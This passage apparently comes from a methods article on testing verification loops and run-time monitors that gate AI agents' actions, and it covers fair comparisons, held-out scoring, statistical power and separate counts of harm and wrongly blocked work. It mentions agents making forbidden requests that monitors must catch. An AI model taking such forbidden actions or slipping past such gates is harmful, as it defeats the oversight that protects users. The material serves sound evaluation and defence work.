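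A monitor can also behave differently when its verdicts are used to block an agent's actions. Ferrando describes one that permanently records a violation when an agent makes a forbidden request. This is right for an audit, but if a gate blocks the agent whenever the record contains a violation, one rejected request will block every valid request after it. The gate has to decide whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened so far.

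A developer can learn more by restoring the environment to step 12, giving the agent the verdict, and letting it continue, as Li, Duan and colleagues did with their critic. This shows how the agent reacts to one verdict. To find out whether the loop helps over a whole task, the developer has to run the agent from the start, with and without the loop.

### A fair test of a loop

Both versions should use the same tasks, model, tools and instructions. The developer should tune the verifier on other tasks, fix it before the test, and alternate runs of the two versions so that a change in the model service affects both. It also helps to check whether the harness alone changes the results. Im ran the 50 airline tasks with the benchmark's standard agent, and again with the gate software installed but switched off. The average score was the same, but 7 tasks succeeded only in the first set and 7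 only in the second.

Those 14 tasks also show why each version needs repeated runs. More than a quarter of the results changed even though every gate was off, so with only one run per task, a useless loop can easily look helpful or harmful.

The version without the loop should be allowed as many tokens as the version with it, to use on longer reasoning or extra attempts. A third version can send back the same number of steps, chosen at random. The JevAct experiments used this comparison to show that one agent gained just as much from reconsidering randomly chosen steps.

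The final score has to come from tests or people that neither the agent nor the verification loop consulted, as with SpecBench's held-out tests.

The analysis should compare results task by task. For each task, Im subtracted one version's number of successes from the other's, then added up the differences. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences 20,000 times showed how often chance alone produced a total as large. Repeated runs make each task's result more reliable but don't replace a wide range of tasks. Suppose a loop turns 10% of tasks from failures into successes and 4% from successes into failures. With one run of each task per version, an 80% chance of detecting that six-point gain requires about 300 tasks, six times as many as the τ²-bench airline set contains.

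The report should give at least four results separately:

| Result | What to count |
| --- | --- |
| Success | Tasks that pass the held-out scoring |
| Harm | Forbidden actions that took effect, including those in tasks scored as solved |
| Cost | Tokens, elapsed time and minutes of human attention |
| Wrongly blocked work | Valid actions that the loop rejected, and how many of those tasks still succeeded |

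A single success rate would not show whether a loop blocks only bad bookings or blocks good ones too. In a small experiment with 6 unsafe requests and 28 safe ones, Ferrando counts the unsafe requests let through separately from the safe requests blocked. Each of two monitors let 2 unsafe requests through when used alone, while both together let none through and blocked no safe requests. Because the requests were scripted, the result shows how to report such a test, not how well the monitors would work with a real agent.

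Few published studies report enough to make these comparisons. Dantas and colleagues list the overhead of six run-time systems, but only one of the figures is in units of time. None of the studies in their survey measured how much the checks changed the duration of a whole task. Dantas and colleagues propose judging systems on three measures: the share of the safety rules that the system can express, the share of tasks completed both correctly and safely, and the added time. A developer would first rule out any system that is too slow or covers too few rules, then choose the one with the highest share of tasks completed correctly and safely.
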